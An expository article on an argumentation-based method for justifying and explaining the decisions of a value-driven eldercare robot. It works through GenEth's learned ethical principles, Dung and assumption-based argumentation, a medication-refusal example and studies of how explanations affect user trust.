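# Argumentation-Based Justification in a Value-Driven Ethical Agent

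## How the eldercare robot learns and applies an ethical principle

A value-driven agent is an autonomous machine that uses an ethical principle to choose each action. A program learns the principle from cases on which ethicists agree. The main example is a robot that assists an elderly person. It reminds her to take her medication, approaches her if she has not moved for a while, and calls in someone else if she does not respond. The robot chooses among these actions by doing arithmetic on lists of whole numbers, and the original version could not explain its choices.

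In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) asked how to write down the knowledge that the eldercare robot uses but does not state, and how to build a formal justification of the robot's decisions from that knowledge. They used formal argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and works out which arguments survive.

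Beishui Liao works on logic at Zhejiang University. Michael Anderson is a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson is a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. They posted their preprint in December 2018 and revised it in October 2019. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the paper online in October 2020 and included it in its 2021 volume. The definitions and numbers that follow come from the revised preprint.

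### The research program behind the robot

The Andersons had by then spent about fifteen years on machine ethics, the attempt to make autonomous systems behave ethically toward people. Their first system, Jeremy, dates to 2004, according to their project site, Machine Ethics. It implemented Jeremy Bentham's hedonistic act utilitarianism, under which the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. They started with this theory because it is easy to compute, but most ethicists think it is incomplete. It has trouble with justice, for example, because it can require sacrificing one person for the benefit of the majority.

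In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson described MedEthEx, a 2006 system that dealt with several duties at once. Its dilemma was whether a health care worker should accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties were respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and beneficence (doing good). The system took a value for each, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. From a few cases with clear answers, it learned that the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if there is any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

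By 2010 the Andersons had put a similar principle into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, explains how it worked. An overseer, typically a physician, told the robot when the patient should take a medication, how much harm missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur, along with the corresponding figures for the benefit. The robot recalculated its duties as time passed. It issued a reminder once its principle ranked reminding above not reminding, and it e-mailed the overseer only when the patient stood to suffer harm or lose considerable benefit. The Andersons believed this was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

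GenEth and an eldercare robot also led to the value-driven agent. GenEth is a program that learns principles of this kind for any domain in which ethicists can supply cases. The Andersons presented it in 2014 and again in a longer journal paper in 2018. They developed the eldercare robot with Vincent Berenz, a research engineer at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated version and a physical one.

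### Why the robot has duties and no fixed ranking of them

Readers of science fiction may expect a robot's ethics to resemble Isaac Asimov's Three Laws: a robot must not harm a human, must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws. In Asimov's story *The Bicentennial Man*, bullies order a robot to dismantle himself. He has to obey under the Second Law, and he cannot fight them off without breaking the First.

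The Andersons also object to ranked lists in general. A ranking makes its top duty absolute, and Susan Anderson agrees with the philosopher W. D. Ross that no duty is absolute. Ross argued in 1930 that our duties are prima facie, meaning that each one counts in every decision but can give way to stronger duties in a particular situation. For example, people should keep their promises, but someone who could prevent great harm by breaking a trivial promise should break it.

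The robot's battery shows why this matters in practice. Taken strictly, Asimov's ranking would have the robot run any errand, however trivial, until it ran out of power. Michael Anderson's view is that a robot's duty to maintain itself should sometimes win, when nothing else is pressing, and sometimes lose, when its user might come to great harm in the meantime. (The duty implies nothing about the moral status of robots. A robot with a dead battery cannot help anyone.)

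Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, give a further reason for following Ross. Theories with a single absolute duty, such as Bentham's or Kant's, have exceptions, while a list of prima facie duties can include both duties about consequences and other kinds. However, Ross's approach has no rule for resolving conflicts between duties. Its defenders say it is intuitively obvious which duty should prevail in a particular case, but this doesn't help a programmer.

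So the Andersons set out to learn the missing rule from particular cases. According to *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* in Philosophy Now, they took the idea from John Rawls, who proposed generalizing from intuitions about cases, testing the generalization on new cases, and repeating until principle and intuition agree. The Andersons add that the cases must be ones on which ethicists agree, and that machines should not decide matters on which ethicists disagree. They expect agreement to come fairly easily in the relevant domains because they think we are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat each other. Not everyone in machine ethics accepts this reliance on intuition.

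### How GenEth learns a principle

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) begin with features, which are the ethically relevant aspects of an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature has a corresponding duty to minimize or maximize it. For ethical purposes, they represent an action solely by its duty vector, a list of integers recording how far the action satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) each duty.

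A case compares two actions. Subtracting the duty vector of the worse action from that of the better one gives a positive case, and subtracting the other way round gives a negative case. A principle is a set of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for the difference on every duty. The principle ranks action a₁ above action a₂ if the differences meet every minimum in at least one clause, that is, if there is some clause j such that Δdᵢ ≥ vᵢⱼ for every duty i. Here Δdᵢ is a₁'s value on duty i minus a₂'s, and vᵢⱼ is the minimum that clause j sets for that duty.

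The Andersons' worked example concerns a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, an object is ahead and the driver moves into another lane, which is clear. The three relevant duties are preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In that order, taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). Leaving the driver alone is the better action, so the positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2).

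Each duty value lies between −1 and 1, so each difference lies between −2 and 2. GenEth starts with a single clause at the lowest possible bounds, (−2, −2, −2). Every comparison satisfies this clause, so all actions count as equally good. GenEth then raises the bounds until the clause no longer covers any negative case. For the first case, raising the third bound by one is enough, because the clause (−2, −2, −1) covers (0, 0, 2) and excludes (0, 0, −2).

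In the second case, the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). This time taking control is better, so the positive case is (0, 2, −2). The clause from the first case wrongly excludes it, because the clause requires at least −1 on autonomy, and wrongly covers the reverse, (0, −2, 2).

GenEth therefore goes back to (−2, −2, −2) and works with both cases together. Raising the second and third bounds to −1 excludes both negative cases, but also the second positive case. GenEth then adds another clause at the lowest bounds and raises them until the clause covers that positive case but no negative ones. The resulting principle has two clauses, (−2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, −2).

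| Difference | Kind of case | Clause (−2, −1, −1) | Clause (−2, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2) | first, positive | covers it | excludes it |
| (0, 0, −2) | first, negative | excludes it | excludes it |
| (0, 2, −2) | second, positive | excludes it | covers it |
| (0, −2, 2) | second, negative | excludes it | excludes it |

An action passes if it is no more than one degree worse than the alternative on either lane-keeping or autonomy. It also passes if it is at least one degree better on lane-keeping, regardless of its effect on autonomy.

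Adding cases can change the terms used to describe cases as well as the principle's clauses. The third case, a driver speeding to a hospital, adds two features (the speed limit and imminent harm to persons) but needs no new clause. The fourth, in which the driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, needs a third clause and a wider range of values for two duties. After six cases the principle has five clauses. Ethicists sometimes judge two cases differently even though their numerical descriptions are identical. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist then has to find a feature missing from the description or a difference of degree that it was too coarse to show.

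Anderson and Anderson report an earlier proof that a linear weighting, which gives each duty a weight and adds up the scores, cannot capture the way duties interact. They instead use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. It can work with very few examples, which is all that ethicists are likely to provide, and it produces clauses that a person can read.

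GenEth also keeps its bounds as low as the cases permit, so that the principle covers comparisons nobody has judged. The first clause above therefore covers even an action that is one degree worse than its rival on both lane-keeping and autonomy. The rival also satisfies the principle when compared with that action, so the two count as equals. Suppose three actions have duty vectors (0, −1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The first equals the second and the second equals the third, but comparing the first with the third gives a difference of (0, −2, −2), which neither clause covers, so the third is strictly better than the first. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive ordering of actions, but the learning procedure guarantees only that the principle gets its training cases right, and here the ordering is not transitive. This does no harm when a car has two options,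 but when a robot sorts six, a sorting routine that compared only neighbors would accept these three actions with the worst one ranked first.

### From perceptions to an action

The eldercare robot repeats a cycle of three steps. It first reduces the state of the world to ten perceptions, each of them true or false:

- about the battery: low battery, fully charged;
- about medication: medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication;
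- about the patient's activity: persistent immobility, engaged, no interaction;
- about warnings: warned, ignored warning.

These come from sensor data combined with what the overseer has entered in advance.

The second step gives every available action a duty vector. The robot has six actions. It can *charge* its battery, *remind* the patient that a medication is due, which includes fetching it for her, or *engage* her if she has been immobile for some time. If she refuses the medication or does not respond to being engaged, it can *warn* her that it will notify an overseer, and if she does not respond positively to the warning, it can *notify* the overseer. When there is nothing to do, it can *seek task*, which means returning to a position where it waits for work.

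Seven duties apply to each action: honor commitments, maintain readiness, minimize harm to the patient, maximize good to the patient, minimize non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. Maintaining readiness is the duty of self-maintenance that Asimov ranked last. Together, the six vectors form the situation's action matrix, which contains 42 numbers.

Ten true-or-false perceptions allow 1,024 combinations, so writing out every matrix by hand would take more than 43,000 numbers. The robot instead uses a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the perceptions that leads to the duty values for each action. A learning program derived the tree from examples supplied by the project's own ethicist, each pairing a situation with its matrix. The tree therefore draws on fewer people's judgment than the principle, which is supposed to rest on a consensus. Yet changing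 a number the tree produces can change the robot's decision, just as changing a clause of the principle can.

In the third step, the robot sorts the actions, using the principle to decide which of two actions goes first, and performs the top one. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz from April 2017, shows a matrix in which reminding ranks first. Reminding satisfies the duty to honor commitments by 1, and each of the other five actions violates it by 1. But reminding is two degrees behind charging on readiness, and two degrees behind seeking a task on good to the patient.

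One of the ten clauses in the preprint's version of the principle settles all five comparisons. Under this clause, the preferred action must be at least one degree better on commitments and no worse on harm or immobility, but it can be up to three degrees worse on readiness and up to two degrees worse on good to the patient. No clause ranks an action first if it is two degrees worse on commitments, so none of the five other actions can tie with reminding.

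### What the robot could not say

The Andersons had long said that one benefit of explicit principles is that a system can use them to explain its actions. It could identify the clauses that ranked an action first, trace them to the cases they came from, and give both as its reasons. The value-driven agent had an explicit principle but did none of this. Liao and colleagues list four kinds of knowledge that remained implicit in the agent: the relation between perceptions and actions that the decision tree encodes, the ethical consequences of each action, the clauses that decide each comparison, and the cases from which GenEth derived those clauses.

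An ordinary program can easily lose the reasons for its decisions. The robot's decision tree outputs numbers without recording which perceptions made the difference. A comparison returns true or false without the clause that made it true, and the sorting routine outputs an ordered list and discards the comparisons. The cases never reach the robot, because the learning takes place at design time and only the finished principle goes into the software. If a patient asked why the robot had warned her instead of leaving her alone, the program would already have computed most of the answer but kept none of it in a form that anyone could state as a reason.

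## Turning the robot's choice into arguments

In the main example from Liao and colleagues, it is time for the patient's medication, and she has refused to take it after a reminder from the robot. The robot sorts its six actions and concludes that it should warn her that it will notify an overseer. Liao and colleagues aim to reach the same conclusion through arguments for and against each action, so that the reasons for the choice are preserved.

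### Attack, defense and extensions

They build on a theory from Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which is based on the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. In Dung's opening example, two people from warring countries argue about who is blocking negotiations. One says that their government can't negotiate with a government that doesn't recognize it. The other replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. The first then calls the other government terrorist, which would justify not recognizing it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has won.

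Dung's abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and the attacks between them. Once these are specified, the content of the arguments doesn't matter. In the example, the opening argument and the reply attack each other, and the last argument attacks the reply. A set of arguments defends an argument if the set attacks all of that argument's attackers, so the last argument defends the opening one.

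A set is admissible if its members do not attack one another and it defends all of them. An extension is a set of arguments that can be accepted together, and Dung defines four kinds:

- A complete extension is an admissible set that includes every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot be made any larger.
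- A stable extension has no attacks among its members and attacks every argument outside it.

In the negotiation example, all four definitions give the same set, which contains the opening argument and the last one. They differ in a standard puzzle called the Nixon diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both. This gives two arguments that attack each other. Each argument alone forms a preferred and stable extension. The grounded extension is empty, because a cautious reasoner has no reason to choose one over the other.

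Liao and colleagues call an argument skeptically justified if it belongs to every extension of the chosen kind, and credulously justified if it belongs to at least one but not all. Both arguments about Nixon are credulously justified under the preferred and stable definitions. For a robot that has to act, a skeptically justified action is preferable.

Dung also proved that if a framework contains no endless chain of attacks, it has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. With finitely many arguments, an endless chain must contain a cycle. So if the attacks among the robot's arguments form no cycle, all four definitions select the same set of arguments.

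### Where the arguments come from

Dung's theory takes the arguments as given. Assumption-based argumentation (ABA), as described in *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* (Toni, 2014), builds them from rules, assumptions, and a contrary for each assumption. An argument uses the rules to derive a conclusion from assumptions. Arguments can be attacked only through their assumptions, so one argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption the other rests on.

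In Toni's example, a friend offers a walker some lasagna. One rule is that eating good food makes the walker happy, and another is that someone with no fork and dirty hands should not eat. It is a fact that the food is good, while "I eat," "I have no fork" and "my hands are dirty" are assumptions. The argument for happiness assumes "I eat." The argument from the missing fork and dirty hands concludes "I do not eat," which is the contrary of that assumption, so it attacks the argument for happiness. The attack succeeds because nothing in the example shows that the walker has a fork or clean hands.

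Liao and colleagues mention three other formalisms that construct arguments, but they chose ABA because its assumptions and rules suit the robot's decision. They treat accepting an action's ethical consequences, meaning its duty vector, as an assumption. Rules can then lead from accepting those consequences to performing the action or to rejecting another action's consequences. ABA can also handle perceptions that the robot takes to be true by default but may have to withdraw.

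The first version, from 2018, gave each action one argument and had all of these arguments attack one another. The principle, which was not part of any argument, then determined which attacks succeeded. In the revised version, the relevant clause of the principle is a premise of the attacking argument. This is an improvement for anyone who wants to know why an action lost, since the argument against it now contains the ethical reason.

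### The medication refusal in numbers

In the example, three of the robot's ten perceptions are true: medication reminder time, reminded, and refused medication. The other seven are false, so the battery is neither low nor fully charged, and the robot has not yet warned the patient. The decision tree produces the following action matrix. The rows show the seven duties in the paper's order, as do the vectors below.

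| Duty | charge | remind | engage | warn | notify | seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Harm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only warning and notifying satisfy the duty to minimize harm. Both also intrude on the patient's autonomy, and notifying intrudes more.

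Liao and colleagues label the principle's ten clauses u1 to u10. The numbers are the minimum differences on each duty.

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| u2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
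| u5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| u7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

Most clauses can be read as a reason for preferring an action and a limit on what that reason can override. In u7, the reason is that the preferred action is at least one degree better on harm. It must be no worse on immobility, but it may be up to one degree worse on commitments, two on good to the patient, and four on each of readiness, non-interaction and autonomy. Duty values in the paper's examples stay between −2 and 2, so two actions never differ by more than four degrees and a minimum of −4 sets no limit in practice.

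To compare warning with charging, subtract charging's duty vector from warning's and check each difference against a clause:

| | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| warn minus charge | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| minimum in u7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

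Every difference meets its minimum, so u7 ranks warning above charging. Warning is one degree worse than charging on autonomy, and u5 allows no loss there, so u5 does not apply.

Charging cannot also rank above warning. The reverse difference, (0, 1, −2, 0, 0, 1, 0), includes a loss of 2 on harm, and eight of the ten clauses don't allow any loss on harm. The other two, u1 and u2, allow one only if immobility improves, but every action in this situation scores zero on immobility. For the same reason, none of the four actions that score −1 on harm can rank above warning or notifying.

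### Action rules and principle rules

Liao and colleagues turn these numbers into two kinds of rules. An action rule leads from an action's consequences to the action. For example, if the robot accepts the consequences of warning, it should warn. A principle rule combines the consequences of one action with a clause that ranks that action above another, and leads to the rejection of the other action's consequences. If the robot accepts the consequences of warning, and u7 ranks warning above charging, it should reject the consequences of charging. The system generates both kinds of rules from the action matrix and the principle each time the situation changes.

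Charging, warning, notifying and seeking a task have action rules, but reminding and engaging don't, because they satisfy no duty in this situation. In the 2018 version, Liao and colleagues kept rules for such actions. They recognized that removing them might make no difference in their example, but worried about situations where no action satisfies any duty and the robot must choose the least bad one. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't arise here. By u7, warning ranks above both reminding and engaging, and no clause ranks either of them above warning.

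The four remaining actions form six pairs, and Liao and colleagues list one principle rule for each. Warning and notifying both rank above charging and seeking a task by u7, and warning ranks above notifying by u5. Seeking a task ranks above charging by u4, because it is better for the patient and the loss of readiness is within the limit.

Warning must rank above three other actions, and its comparison with seeking a task is the closest. The difference is (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −1, 0), and the two-degree loss on good to the patient is the most that clause u7 allows. If seeking a task did the patient one more degree of good, no clause would rank either action above the other.

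### The ten arguments

Each of the ten rules produces one argument. In the table, "consequences" means the duty vector of the named action.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | consequences of charging | charge | X5, X6, X7 |
| X2 | consequences of warning | warn | none |
| X3 | consequences of notifying | notify | X8 |
| X4 | consequences of seeking a task | seek task | X9, X10 |
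| X5 | consequences of warning, u7 | reject consequences of charging | none |
| X6 | consequences of notifying, u7 | reject consequences of charging | X8 |
| X7 | consequences of seeking a task, u4 | reject consequences of charging | X9, X10 |
| X8 | consequences of warning, u5 | reject consequences of notifying | none |
| X9 | consequences of warning, u7 | reject consequences of seeking a task | none |
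| X10 | consequences of notifying, u7 | reject consequences of seeking a task | X8 |

The last column follows from the definition of attack. X8 concludes that the robot should reject the consequences of notifying, so it attacks every argument that assumes them, which means X6 and X10 as well as X3. If the robot rejects those consequences, it cannot use notifying as a reason against anything else.

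No argument concludes that the robot should reject the consequences of warning, so nothing attacks X2, X5, X8 and X9, the four arguments that assume them. An argument without attackers needs no defense, so every complete extension must include it. Together, these four attack all the others: X5 attacks X1; X8 attacks X3, X6 and X10; and X9 attacks X4 and X7. No other argument can join them, so the only complete extension is {X2, X5, X8, X9}. X2 is its only argument for an action, so the robot should warn the patient.

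Dung's theorem gives the same result because no chain of attacks returns to its starting point; the longest runs from X8 to X10 to X7 to X1. The extension is therefore also grounded, preferred and stable, and warning is skeptically justified under all four definitions.

Some of the attacks have no effect on the outcome. For example, X8's attack removes X10, one of the two objections to seeking a task, but nothing removes the other, X9. X6, X7 and X10 only compare actions that lose to warning, so the robot would reach the same verdict without them.

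### Rules missing from the list

Liao and colleagues' definition gives a principle rule for every clause that ranks one action above another. For these six pairs it yields nine rules, three more than the paper lists. The extra three arise because warning and notifying each rank above charging by u10 as well as u7, and warning ranks above notifying by u3 as well as u5.

When several clauses applied, the 2018 version chose the one closest to the preferred action's duty vector by straight-line distance. This is a strange comparison, since a clause contains differences between two actions and the vector contains the scores of one. When comparing warning with notifying, the method would select u5 (distance 2) over u3 (about 3.7), as in the published list. But it would not explain why u10 is absent, because u7 and u10 are equally far from warning's vector, and also equally far from notifying's.

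The three extra rules would add three arguments. Two of them assume the consequences of warning, so nothing attacks them and they would join the extension. The third assumes the consequences of notifying, and X8 attacks it. The verdict would still be to warn, but the robot would have two clauses to cite against charging and two against notifying.

The list also leaves out a kind of argument that standard ABA includes. In Toni's tutorial, every assumption counts as an argument for itself, and Liao and colleagues follow this convention when they present the Nixon diamond. Under this convention, the robot would also have an argument from the consequences of warning to those same consequences, and a similar argument for each of the other actions. These arguments attack nothing, so they would not affect the choice either.

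### When two actions tie

The main example in the 2018 version shows that a single extension is not guaranteed, although Liao and colleagues did not present it that way. In that example, the battery is low and all other perceptions are false. Charging has the duty vector (0, 2, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0), and seeking a task has (0, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). No other action satisfies any duty.

Subtracting the values for seeking a task from those for charging gives (0, 3, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0), which meets u9 exactly. The reverse difference is (0, −3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), which meets u4, so each action ranks above the other. Under the rules of the revised version, each action's consequences therefore give a reason to reject the other's. This is the Nixon diamond again, with two stable extensions and an empty grounded one. Both actions are credulously justified, but neither is skeptically justified. The 2018 version included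 only the attack in charging's favor and reported charging as the only justified action.

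## How the robot explains its action and its view of the situation

In the medication example, the robot concludes from its arguments that it should warn the patient. Liao and colleagues turn these arguments into an explanation using one definition for a chosen action and another for a rejected one.

### Why the robot warns

To explain a chosen action, the robot first states that the action's argument belongs to the extension. It then explains why it can accept the action's consequences. Either nothing attacks them, or an accepted argument attacks each attacker.

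Warning is the simpler case. Nothing attacks its consequences, (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, −1, 0), so the robot accepts them, and therefore warning's argument, X2, is in the only extension. This whole formal explanation refers to no other action and no clause of the principle.

In their English version of the explanation, Liao and colleagues add that warning's one-degree satisfaction of the duty to minimize harm overrides its one-degree violations of good to the patient and autonomy. The formal explanation contains nothing about overriding, and each clause of the principle compares two actions rather than weighing one action's merits against its own faults.

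The English version fits the comparison with seeking a task fairly well, since warning is two degrees better on harm, two degrees worse on good and one degree worse on autonomy. But good doesn't affect the comparison with charging, since both actions score −1 on it, and harm doesn't affect the comparison with notifying, since both score 1. If the wording for autonomy were "two-degree" instead of "one-degree", the same sentence would describe notifying, which the robot rejects.

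A full answer to "why warn?" therefore needs X5, X8 and X9, the arguments against the alternatives. The robot has all three available because they are in the extension, but the definition doesn't require them.

### Why it does not charge

The explanation of a rejected action includes an accepted argument that attacks the action's argument. It also includes the premises of the attack, which are a clause and the consequences of another action. For charging, the only such argument is X5, which is based on clause u7 and the consequences of warning.

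Liao and colleagues also explain this in English, saying that satisfying the duty to minimize harm by one degree, even while violating autonomy by one, is preferable to satisfying readiness by one. They leave out good to the patient because the two actions are equal on it. But they also leave out that charging violates the duty to minimize harm by one degree, which accounts for half of the two-degree difference between the actions on that duty.

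The omission doesn't change the verdict, because u7 requires a gap of only one degree, but it misstates the reason. The ranking depends on how much better warning is than charging. If warning scored 0 on harm, u7 would still rank it above charging, even though warning would no longer satisfy the duty.

Clause u7 would support this answer: "Warning you is two degrees better than charging my battery at keeping you from harm, and one degree would have been enough. It is no worse at preventing long immobility, and the two actions are equal in keeping my commitments and doing you good. Warning you does less for my battery and intrudes more on your choices, but my principle allows any loss on those two duties when harm prevention improves this way." A patient would probably prefer a shorter version without the degrees, but it should still compare the two actions.

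X8, the explanation for not notifying the overseer, has a different problem. It relies on u5, which requires only that warning be no more than one degree worse on readiness and no worse on any other duty. Two identical actions would satisfy u5, so citing it does not point to autonomy, the only duty on which warning and notifying differ. Citing u3 would, because it requires warning to be at least one degree better on autonomy. The published list omits u3, so the robot cannot give its best explanation.

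The robot cannot explain why it didn't just remind the patient again, which might be the question a patient is most likely to ask. The definition covers only actions whose arguments lose, and reminding has no argument. The two actions are still easy to compare. Warning is one degree better than reminding on commitments and readiness, two degrees better on harm, equal on good and one degree worse on autonomy, which meets u7.

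### When the sensors disagree

So far the robot has treated its perceptions as facts. Liao and colleagues give the original robot a second set of arguments, about the perceptions themselves. In their example, the patient has again refused her medication, but the sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged. A new perception, "battery abnormal," is also true.

The robot starts with three assumptions: the battery is low, it is fully charged, and it is not abnormal. It also has three rules:

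- If the battery is low, it is not fully charged.
- If the battery is fully charged and not abnormal, it is not low.
- The battery is abnormal. (This rule has no conditions, so it states a fact.)

These produce six arguments, including one from each assumption to itself.

| Argument | Assumptions | Conclusion | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | fully charged | fully charged | Y4 |
| Y2 | low | low | Y5 |
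| Y3 | not abnormal | not abnormal | Y6 |
| Y4 | low | not fully charged | Y5 |
| Y5 | fully charged, not abnormal | not low | Y4, Y6 |
| Y6 | none | abnormal | none |

Y6 has no attackers, so every complete extension includes it. It attacks Y3 and Y5, which rules both out. Y5 is the only attacker of Y2 and Y4, so Y6 defends both and they join the extension. Y4 then rules out Y1. The result is {Y2, Y4, Y6}, which means the battery is low, not fully charged, and abnormal.

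Liao and colleagues describe this graph as acyclic, but Y4 and Y5 attack each other, so Dung's theorem about frameworks without endless chains of attack doesn't apply. The extension is still unique because the derivation never involves a choice, and it is stable because it attacks every argument outside it.

Without the abnormality flag, Y6 disappears and nothing breaks the deadlock between Y4 and Y5. This leaves two stable extensions, {Y1, Y3, Y5} with a full battery and {Y2, Y3, Y4} with a low one. Under the paper's definition, a situation is skeptically justified only if the robot can skeptically accept or reject every assumption, so here it would have no skeptically justified situation to act on. The example takes the flag as given. Its rules also favor the low reading, which counts against a full one whatever the state of the battery, while a full reading counts only if the battery is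 normal. This is a sensible precaution for a robot that should not run out of power, but a designer has to build it in.

To explain its view of the situation, the robot goes through the assumptions one by one. It accepts that the battery is low because Y4 and Y6 both attack Y5, the only argument against this. Y4 itself assumes a low battery, so only Y6 provides independent support. The robot rejects "fully charged" because of Y4 and "not abnormal" because of Y6. In plain English, it could tell the patient that it considers its battery low, despite a full reading, because the battery is abnormal and it relies on a full reading only when the battery is normal. This is more informative than the formal explanation for warning, since it includes the opposing evidence and why the robot sets it aside.

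The robot then computes a new action matrix from the corrected perceptions. Charging now satisfies readiness by 2 instead of 1, reminding and engaging violate it by 2 instead of 1, and the other scores stay the same. Subtracting charging's vector from warning's gives (0, −2, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0), which still meets u7, so the robot warns the patient again.

Liao and colleagues say that the rules are the same as before, apart from the label for the situation, but by their own definition there should be one more rule. By u9, charging now also ranks above seeking a task, so the two tie, as they did in the 2018 example. The tie doesn't matter here because warning defeats both.

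The robot would also have warned her if it had believed the other reading. In the formal description of the original refusal, the battery is fully charged and the robot still chooses to warn her. The example shows how the robot can resolve a conflict between sensors and explain the result, but the correction doesn't change the robot's action. Conflicting evidence about whether the patient had refused her medication would be a better test, since there would be little point in warning her if she had taken it.

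### What the explanations leave out

No argument for warning the patient mentions that she refused her medication, though someone who asked why the robot warned her would expect to hear this. The refusal affects the arguments only through the decision tree's scores. Liao and colleagues give no rules for how the tree assigns those scores, so the robot can report that warning scores 1 on harm but can't explain why.

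Some of the scores would benefit from an explanation. In the original example, charging satisfies the duty to maintain readiness even though the battery is full. Adding one looks fairly easy, because each path through a decision tree is a list of conditions that leads to a value, and a programmer could write each path as a rule.

The explanation also leaves out the cases behind the clauses. Liao and colleagues leave linking clauses to cases for future work. This is harder to do because different cases may be responsible for different numbers in the same clause.

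The two-clause principle for the self-driving car shows what such a link could look like. The clause (−2, 1, −2) covers the case of the drifting driver, but its minimum of 1 on lane-keeping comes from the case of the driver who changes lanes to avoid an object. If the minimum were 0, the clause would rank taking control above leaving that driver alone, which the ethicist judged to be wrong. A useful explanation would cite both cases, one as the precedent and the other as the reason for the limit. For the eldercare robot, it would identify the judgments that let u7 trade away two degrees of good to the patient but not three. (Whether those judgments deserve trust is a separate matter.)

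The robot gives its explanation once and cannot take follow-up questions. Liao and colleagues suggest argument-based dialogue as a further step. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) develops such dialogues for a more general framework and proves that they match the formal standards for accepting an argument. The robot's dialogue about charging would be short, because X5 counters the argument for charging and has no counterargument.

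### How people respond to explanations

Liao and colleagues expect users to be more likely to trust systems that can argue formally for their actions, but they ran no user study. They chose to focus on justification because of an experiment by Ye and Johnson (1995), reported in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. Twenty practicing auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of its reasoning steps, a justification giving the grounds for them, and an account of its overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification was the most effective type at changing their attitudes.

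Ye and Johnson expected this to hold in other fields where decisions are consequential, depend on judgment and are hard to verify. Eldercare may be such a field, although a patient who disagrees with a robot about her own pills is in a different position from an auditor weighing professional advice. The larger problem is that the experiment measured changes in belief. An explanation that makes people accept advice more readily is useful only if the advice is good or the explanation also helps them notice when it is bad.

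Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this directly with language models in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and three of the groups are shown here.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
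|---|---|---|
| answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, while arguments on both sides made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the differences for wrong answers are small. Each group judged about a hundred wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgments, and Palod and colleagues give no significance test alongside these rates. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that persuasive explanations appeared to make people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate.

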